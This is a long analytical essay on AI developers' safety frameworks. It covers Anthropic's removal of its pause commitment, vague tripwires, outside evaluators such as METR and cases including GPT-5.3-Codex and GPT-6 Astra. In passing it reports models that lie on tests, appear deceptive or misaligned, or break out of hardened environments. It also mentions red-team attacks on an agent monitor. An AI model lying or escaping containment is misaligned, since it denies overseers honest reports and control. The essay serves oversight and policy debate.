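Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't build the safeguards. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, because a company planning to use an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer was publishing in such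 a structured way.

They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends deployment will attract less attention. They worry less than some critics because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

A promise to pause can be useful even if a company is unlikely to keep it in full, because the company may work harder or delay a little longer to avoid breaking it. Karnofsky concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training, but he hopes that more realistic goals will make up for it.

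Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. If competition is really the obstacle, they say, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

The angriest critics had believed the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes how someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

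Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He was right that the 2023 text had a definite pause condition, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a reader who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a condition the company can delete. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, accepts that much of the early text and many of his colleagues' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

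Neither thezvi nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have paused just because it once said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but he wants Anthropic held accountable for promising to pause. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he objects that people relied on the promise, and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust each other's commitments. He thinks Anthropic should say what it "intends" to do and stop using the word "committed".

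Karnofsky responds that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, or of people who made important plans based on such promises. Other projects he worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he expected the same here. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year.

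A year of internal argument is some protection, but outsiders can't observe or rely on it. A developer could give them a firmer assurance by promising six months' public notice before weakening any commitment. It could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't remove an inconvenient rule just before the rule applied. Karnofsky's timing partly addresses this concern. He thought waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal, and that using the escape clause would teach other companies to abandon their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

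Other critics accept that political support for strict regulation was weak but partly blame Anthropic for it. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, wants Amodei to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky says he is disappointed by the lack of political support, and agrees that society can't leave the problem to companies. He thinks the new policy is more honest about this, because Anthropic now says it can't guarantee low risk by itself. By September Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, which answers some of this criticism, although Anthropic had already removed its own pause clause.

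### Testing the argument from competition

The new policy is based on the claim that the world may be less safe if one careful developer stops while others continue. Whether this is true depends on how the others would respond.

Suppose a careful developer, A, has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a less careful one, B, has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9 percent. If A stops and B's risk stays the same, the total risk falls to 5 percent. It is safer for A to continue only if B's risk would rise above 6.9 percent without A.

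A's departure would therefore have to increase B's risk by more than 1.9 percentage points, or nearly two fifths; it is not enough for B to be more dangerous than A. Such an increase could happen if B became more reckless without A's example, or had no safety research to copy.

If the risks overlap, the required increase is smaller. Terrorists who can't get help from A's model may use B's. If B's model could cause every catastrophe that A's could, A adds nothing to the 5 percent, and even a small increase in B's risk would justify staying. The risks of models escaping their own developers' control are probably more independent of each other.

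The number of competitors matters too. If A has four rivals with independent risks of 5 percent each, A should stay if leaving would raise each rival's risk above about 5.5 percent. But A probably has less influence over each of four rivals than it would over one.

A's case for staying is much harder to make if its own risk is large. If A's risk is 10 percent, the joint risk is 14.5 percent, so B's risk would have to nearly triple after A left for staying to be the safer choice. thezvi fears that "you should see the other guys" will become a universal excuse. It shouldn't, because the more dangerous A's own models become, the more good A has to do by staying.

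A pause is also temporary, unlike leaving for good. Suppose A could reduce its risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent by waiting for better safeguards. If B's risk stayed at 5 percent, the wait would lower the joint risk from about 6.9 percent to 5.5 percent. Going ahead immediately would be safer only if the wait pushed B's risk above about 6.4 percent. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to do that, but a delay of several years might.

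The best evidence that a careful developer influences its rivals is that, by Williams and Freund's count, eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Several laws then drew on the same idea. This supports staying in the industry, but Anthropic had that influence when its own policy contained a strict pause clause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat from that clause without copying its new reports and roadmaps. If they do, a careful developer's presence could make its rivals less careful.

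Competition from A may also make B hurry. If B would slow down without such a strong competitor, B's risk would fall below 5 percent and the argument for staying would fail. Many people had understood Anthropic to be promising not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, though its employees later denied that it had promised this. By early 2026 thezvi considered Anthropic's models to be clearly at that frontier.

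Anthropic argues that a developer that stops would lose its ability to do safety research. That is plausible for a long pause, because some problems may appear only in the most capable models. But a short pause can increase safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security during its six-week delay. In the same article, Amodei estimates that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week pause would use up a noticeable part of a lead of a few months, while a two-year pause would eliminate it.

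Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This counts a little against Karnofsky's expectation that a company pausing alone would mainly help its competitors, though one day's trading is weak evidence and he had a much longer pause in mind.

So the argument from competition is strongest against an open-ended pause to achieve something nobody yet knows how to do, such as security against the most capable states. It is much weaker against a delay of weeks or months to finish safeguards that engineers already understand. Version 3.0 removed the general obligation to pause in both cases, but Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay for up to, say, three months when it had a specific plan for completing the missing safeguards.

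Nobody has measured how B would behave without A, and A has a financial interest in the answer. When Anthropic relies on this argument to justify a high risk, it must now compare its rivals' safeguards with its own. It doesn't have to estimate how much more dangerous those rivals would become if Anthropic paused, although the argument depends on the size of that effect.

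## Who decides that a tripwire has been crossed

Under most safety frameworks, the same company defines the tripwire, tests the model, interprets the results and chooses the response, and it can also rewrite the policy. Critics argue that when the wording is vague, a company with all these roles can reach whatever conclusion suits it without visibly breaking its commitment.

### One phrase, two readings

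OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model High for weapons if it provided "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. To try this wording on a realistic result, suppose a developer had obtained the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues with its own model.

A reader who looks for improved assistance would point to the estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, call that improvement meaningful, and apply the safeguards.

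Another reader looks for people who can now do something they couldn't before. Very few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI, and the estimate of 1.4 was also compatible with no effect. This reader concludes that the model doesn't enable "anyone" and releases it without the safeguards.

Both readers can be honest, because the phrase sets no minimum improvement, no share of people who must succeed, and no baseline for comparison. If each new model raises novices' success rate by a fifth, a company that compares it only with the previous model may never see a meaningful jump, yet five releases would raise the rate to about two and a half times its original level.

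A stricter version could require the safeguards unless a trial shows that the model raises the completion rate by less than 5 percentage points over using the internet alone. The data from this trial can't rule out a gain of 6 points, so the safeguards would apply, and outsiders could check the arithmetic. The developer would still have chosen the task, the participants and the 5-point threshold.

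### How twelve frameworks score

Vague wording is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

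Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A composite framework that took the best existing treatment of each criterion would score 54 percent according to the abstract but 51 according to the results section, because the paper reports two different maximum scores for the criteria on analysing risk. On either figure, a typical company could nearly triple its score by copying the best of what its competitors have written.

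Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical tripwires, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

One criterion covers halting development. To score well, a company has to commit clearly to stop if it can't achieve the required safeguards, and to stay stopped until it can. Four companies scored 50 percent and the other eight scored 25 or less. The four partial successes show how a company can promise to halt and still keep most of the decision:

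- **OpenAI** promised to halt development at its Critical level, but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- **Anthropic** promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawing models as a last resort, but used weaker language about deployment.
- **Meta** promised to stop if its mitigations failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a rival's model could do the same damage, Meta could say its own wasn't unique.
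- **xAI** wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0, which appeared after the assessment closed, would presumably score lower on this criterion because it has no general promise to pause.

These percentages measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little gets a low score, while one that makes detailed promises and ignores them gets a high one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document even though it had promised to share evaluation results. Their ranking gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, whose ratings also consider what companies do, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

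The criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is in the right place. A tripwire set so high that no model could reach it before causing a disaster could still earn good marks. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study is therefore weak evidence about which company is safest, but better evidence that outsiders can't use these documents to predict what a company will do, because that conclusion depends on the wording, which the researchers examined.

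### Judging models by yesterday's standards

A company can also revise a tripwire after its models approach it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework that omitted those thresholds. xAI had never formally adopted the draft, and it may have had good reasons to change it. But anyone relying on the draft would have expected safeguards that the final version didn't require.

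One proposed response is a retroactive if-then commitment, under which developers would adopt the safeguards they would have promised if they had written commitments several years ago. According to this argument, a commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close. On this view, because nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, companies should stop development at least until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Restrictions would be justified even if it were unclear whether a model had crossed the line, because it is enough that the system may be dangerous.

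The argument is right that standards slip. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can be treated as routine in a safety report once several models have shown it and nothing terrible has followed.

However, nobody wrote the 2020 commitment at the time. A critic who writes it today knows what the models can do and can choose a tripwire they have crossed. A developer can use the same knowledge to choose one they haven't. Some old tripwires were also mistakes, as Anthropic concluded about its 2023 tripwire for models that could copy themselves. And waiting until researchers agree could give the most pessimistic of them a veto.

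A more modest rule would apply only to thresholds that a company had published. If the company weakened or deleted one, it would keep testing against the old version for a few years and report when a model crossed it. The company could still correct its mistakes, but readers would see which models the change had affected.

### The incentive not to declare

A developer that declares a model has crossed a tripwire must do whatever the "then" part of its commitment requires. The more burdensome this is, the stronger the developer's reason to conclude that the "if" part isn't met. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive, which could have made its risk assessments misleading, as one of its reasons for replacing its policy in February 2026.

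A more expensive required response could make a company much less willing to declare that a tripwire has been crossed. To use invented numbers, suppose that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and that the safeguards would prevent this loss. If the safeguards cost $100 million, declaring saves the company money on average when it puts the chance of danger above 1 percent. If the commitment instead requires a pause costing $5 billion, declaring saves money on average only when the company puts that chance above 50 percent.

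Suppose the damage to the public would be $100 billion. A pause costing the same $5 billion would then be worthwhile for the public if the chance of that damage were above 5 percent. The company's interest conflicts with the public's when the chance is between 5 and 50 percent, and inconclusive tests can easily leave the estimate in that range.

The company can avoid finding that a tripwire has been crossed without falsifying anything. It can ask for another test, question whether the last one was realistic, or give more weight to the reader who looks for people newly able to build a weapon. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to keep up with competitors.

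A strict rule, as Hobbhahn proposes, removes motivated reasoning only if someone other than the company decides when the rule applies. If the company decides, the motivated reasoning shifts from whether it should pause to whether it has reached the point where it must. Anthropic's experience seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's remedy, since the company says the hard constraint in its old policy distorted its incentives, but Anthropic also decided whether that constraint applied.

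Anthropic chose to reduce the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been met. This makes it easier to be candid, and it may have worked, since by Zinner's account the company was willing to tell investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. That is only one case, and it may have other explanations. Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, and a company may want investors to think its models are powerful. Reducing the consequences also means that a declaration protects fewer people, even if it is honest.

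Drafters can reduce a company's incentive to deny that a tripwire has been crossed, without giving up the safeguards, by adding intermediate steps. The first warning sign might require only further tests, the next might restrict the model to vetted users, and a pause would follow only if those measures proved inadequate. Each admission would then disrupt the business less than going straight from normal operations to a pause. The final step would still be expensive, so the company would still have a reason to avoid it.

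### Whether tripwires can be precise

Defenders of looser wording reply that the science is too young for anyone to write exact thresholds. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has called it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for much more advanced models. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, accepting that low scores may be natural in a field with little of the experience that aviation and nuclear power have gained over decades.

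A precise threshold can also be wrong. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with one of the few numerical tripwires. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The companies measure progress differently, but a threefold acceleration would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and fall short of OpenAI's. Neither company has shown that danger begins at the threshold it chose.

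Exact numbers also lead to arguments about small differences, such as the gap between the doubling that Anthropic requires and the factor of 1.97 that METR reportedly calculated. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough for that gap to matter, so a sensible rule would treat 1.97 as a reason to act.

Negligence law requires people to take "reasonable care", which is vaguer than most tripwires, and it works tolerably well. That is a good reason not to demand a number for every tripwire, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer. The standard works because a court applies it, and the defendant can't decide the case or change the wording during the trial.

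A commitment can set out a precise procedure even while the science of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, is immature. It can name who decides, set a deadline, list the evidence they must see, and state what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

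Matteo Pistillo, an AI policy researcher, has proposed making tripwires more uniform. Companies would define them by precursor capabilities, the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do the dangerous task, and standards bodies would draw up a common list. Companies would also promise safety cases at set stages of development and choose their safeguards according to how convincing those cases were. A common list would stop each developer from wording its own tripwires and would give earlier warning, but passing these tests, like passing other quick tests, would prove little.

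### Giving somebody else a say

The main proposals for outside checks differ in which of the developer's roles they take away.

| Arrangement | Who words the tripwire | Who tests the model | Who interprets the results | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management alone | Management | Management | Management | Management |
| Board approval | Management, usually with the board | Management | Management, then the board | Management or the board |
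| Outside review | Developer | Mostly the developer | Both, and they may disagree publicly | Developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Both | Both, with similar information | Developer |
| Government body with blocking powers | Government | Government or approved testers | Government | Government |

A board can overrule a chief executive, which no private reviewer can do. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the company's decision to go ahead depends partly on comparing its contribution to the risk with that of competitors. But directors usually rely on management for information, and they are responsible for the company's finances, so a board is least independent when a pause would be expensive.

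**Outside reviewers.** Version 3.0 also requires an annual outside check that Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check can confirm that a report appeared on time, but not that its conclusion was right. An outside review of the report itself is required only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that wider review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to hire such organisations would help create them, and that until then Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

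Voluntary reviews can still find fault with a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

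Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had trouble spotting the weaknesses in the survey. But this kind of reviewer can only publish its objections, and the developer decides whether to act on them.

The developer also controls what the reviewer sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, discloses that they could redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. The report also discloses that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A reviewer that wants every company to stay until the end has a reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

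**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. They can see evidence as employees collect it, not only what is selected for the finished report. METR once had no such access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its earlier statement that it had tried out informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

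That changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave a METR team access that the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as employee-like. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but it can let outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

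METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The team can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of information was removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

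The right to publish matters because all twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside findings. But Anthropic doesn't give it to every evaluator. UA.News describes three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish freely. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level.

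Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because large banks have whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and thinks their number should grow as its models become more capable.

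Krell is probably right about auditing everything Anthropic does, but checking whether one model has crossed one tripwire is a smaller job. Six specialists with good access could do it well if they chose where to look. Bank inspectors also have government authority, which METR wouldn't gain by hiring more staff.

METR's finances make it fairly independent. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. It depends on developers mainly for access, which Anthropic granted voluntarily and could presumably end. METR also helped invent the kind of policy it now assesses, so it may be better at judging whether a company has followed such a policy than whether the whole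 approach is adequate.

Giving outsiders access creates some risk, because each additional person or organisation is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators, according to UA.News. It has already let outsiders test one of its safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. These exercises show whether a safeguard works, but they last only a few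 weeks, while a decision about a tripwire may depend on evidence from months of training and testing.

A developer could give an evaluator the power to decide, as well as the right to publish. Its policy could state that the next level of safeguards applies whenever a named evaluator finds that the company hasn't shown its model to be below the tripwire. Under such a clause, METR's criticism in May would have obliged Anthropic either to produce better evidence or to act as though its model had crossed the threshold. A small nonprofit could then impose very large costs on a company, and the company would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient evaluator or repeal the clause. Requiring long notice before any change would help guard against repeal.

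The alternative is for a government to take over the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't think Amodei should have so much power over the outcome, even if his concern is genuine.

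Amodei has since proposed giving up some of Anthropic's authority to decide. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that his November plan would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Government agencies or authorised outside testers could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For now, Anthropic makes these decisions itself. Amodei has also made an if-then commitment whose tripwire is Anthropic's own belief. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

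A government body that set the tripwires and judged the results would take the most control away from developers, but it would still depend on them for much of its information. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information, so the two remedies work better together. Officials would also have their own incentives. A regulator who expects more blame for a disaster than for a delayed medicine may declare a tripwire crossed too early. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival has much the same reason as a company to declare it too late.

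## What developers did when tripwires were reached

In each of four announcements between May 2025 and September 2026, a company acknowledged for the first time that a model had reached, or might have reached, a particular danger level. The same questions apply to all four: what the policy required, who declared the tripwire reached, whether the safeguards were ready, and whether the company delayed anything.

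### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined. Its policy required those safeguards for any model that crossed the basic weapons threshold, or that Anthropic couldn't show to be below it. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, but didn't claim that it did.

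Part of the evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. The result was worrying but not decisive, because someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

Anthropic made the decision itself and announced no delay. It had the safeguards ready at launch, mainly tighter security around the weights and classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons questions. But it had narrowed the required security standard eight days earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the new version no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but readers can't tell whether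 it would have been ready under the earlier standard.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices, held that summer with the leading models of the time, later suggested that typical novices were unlikely to get a very large benefit from such models. The alarm over Opus 4 may therefore have been false. If so, it did little harm, because the classifiers affected few ordinary users and Anthropic could still sell the model.

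OpenAI made a similar decision when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model that meets it needs High-standard security and safeguards against misuse before release.

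Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI had the safeguards in place at launch and announced no delay. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its preparations in June 2025, when it saw its models approaching the threshold.

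When an if-then commitment works as intended, the company expects to reach a tripwire, builds the safeguards in time, and never has to pause. But outsiders would see the same thing if a company built its safeguards at its own pace and declared the threshold reached only once they were ready, because in both cases a new model, a rating and a set of safeguards appear on the same day. To tell the two cases apart, they would need dated test results for the models released shortly before, which the company had rated below the threshold.

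### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, which a High rating in biology does not.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without meeting this requirement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

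OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for this ability, though a spokesperson said substitute tests and the company's experts had not found it in GPT-5.3-Codex.

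The dispute is about how to read two neighbouring columns of a table. The requirements column lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no condition attached. The risk column describes models that could get round OpenAI's technical restrictions "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI applies that condition to the requirement as well. Another entry in the framework gives this reading some support, since it lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy. But the same entry also calls for the report if a model is High in any tracked area, which supports the critics' reading equally well.

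Two of those critics, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Their reading of the table is the better one, because a condition that decides whether a safeguard applies at all should appear in the requirement, and someone who read only the list of requirements would not suspect that a condition existed.

Even if OpenAI has described its intention correctly, the rule is weak because it makes a safeguard depend on a capability for which OpenAI lacks a reliable test. A model could have the capability without anyone finding out. OpenAI had rated the model High in cyber because it couldn't rule out that level of cyber capability, yet it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A drafter can prevent this mismatch by requiring the safeguards unless the developer shows that the model lacks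 the extra capability.

OpenAI released the model on schedule, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

### Models that nobody declared

These cases all began with an announcement by the company, so they can't show how often a model reaches a threshold without the company announcing it. Gallagher describes two releases where this may have happened.

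In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that an AI agent that writes and runs code may be more likely than a chatbot to escape human control. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

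Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

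Deep Think's high reasoning score suggests that Google should have published fresh evaluations. The score doesn't show that the model had reached a dangerous capability, but without those evaluations nobody outside Google could tell whether it had.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer's policy clearly could have stopped development. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard for its safeguards and security. The framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

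The main events happened over about six weeks in 2026. Several involve reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the results they want.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case |
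| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment; kept its largest planned RL run on hold and many Astra workloads paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run under new safety and security requirements |
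| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new controls and continued smaller-scale training under them. It never stopped all work on Astra. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the duty to halt development began and what was enough to end it.

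The framework's section on Critical models also covers those "forecasted to reach" that level, which suggests that the duty began by 7 August. OpenAI seems to have accepted this in practice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as one that the framework required. If the duty instead began only when OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical, it began on 1 September, and the halt would have lasted no time because OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

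It is even less clear when the halt should end. Taken literally, the instruction applies until OpenAI has "specified" a Critical standard, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish one. On 7 August, OpenAI listed measures including isolated testing environments, restricted network access, better protection of the weights and monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent. If that list counts as a standard, OpenAI met the condition on the day it announced the problem. If the standard had to be a finished document with tests for whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI may not have met the condition even by September.

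An auditor could therefore defend any answer from no halt to a complete halt of several weeks. OpenAI's response was in between. It followed the rule's apparent purpose, which was to keep OpenAI from developing a Critical model without suitable protection. But someone who read the framework in 2025 would have expected work on Astra to stop.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. This wasn't a promise, but the update mattered because the framework didn't specify the safeguards for Critical models. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. The company was still grading new models by the framework's High and Critical levels in November,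 and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

OpenAI itself declared that the model had reached the tripwire and decided to release it, although it promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

The evidence was much stronger than in the biology cases because testers can let a model attack real software in a laboratory, while for biological weapons they have to rely on indirect tests. OpenAI first used a benchmark on which Astra scored 100 percent, but worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened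 browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. In 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule the capability out to declaring that it had been reached.

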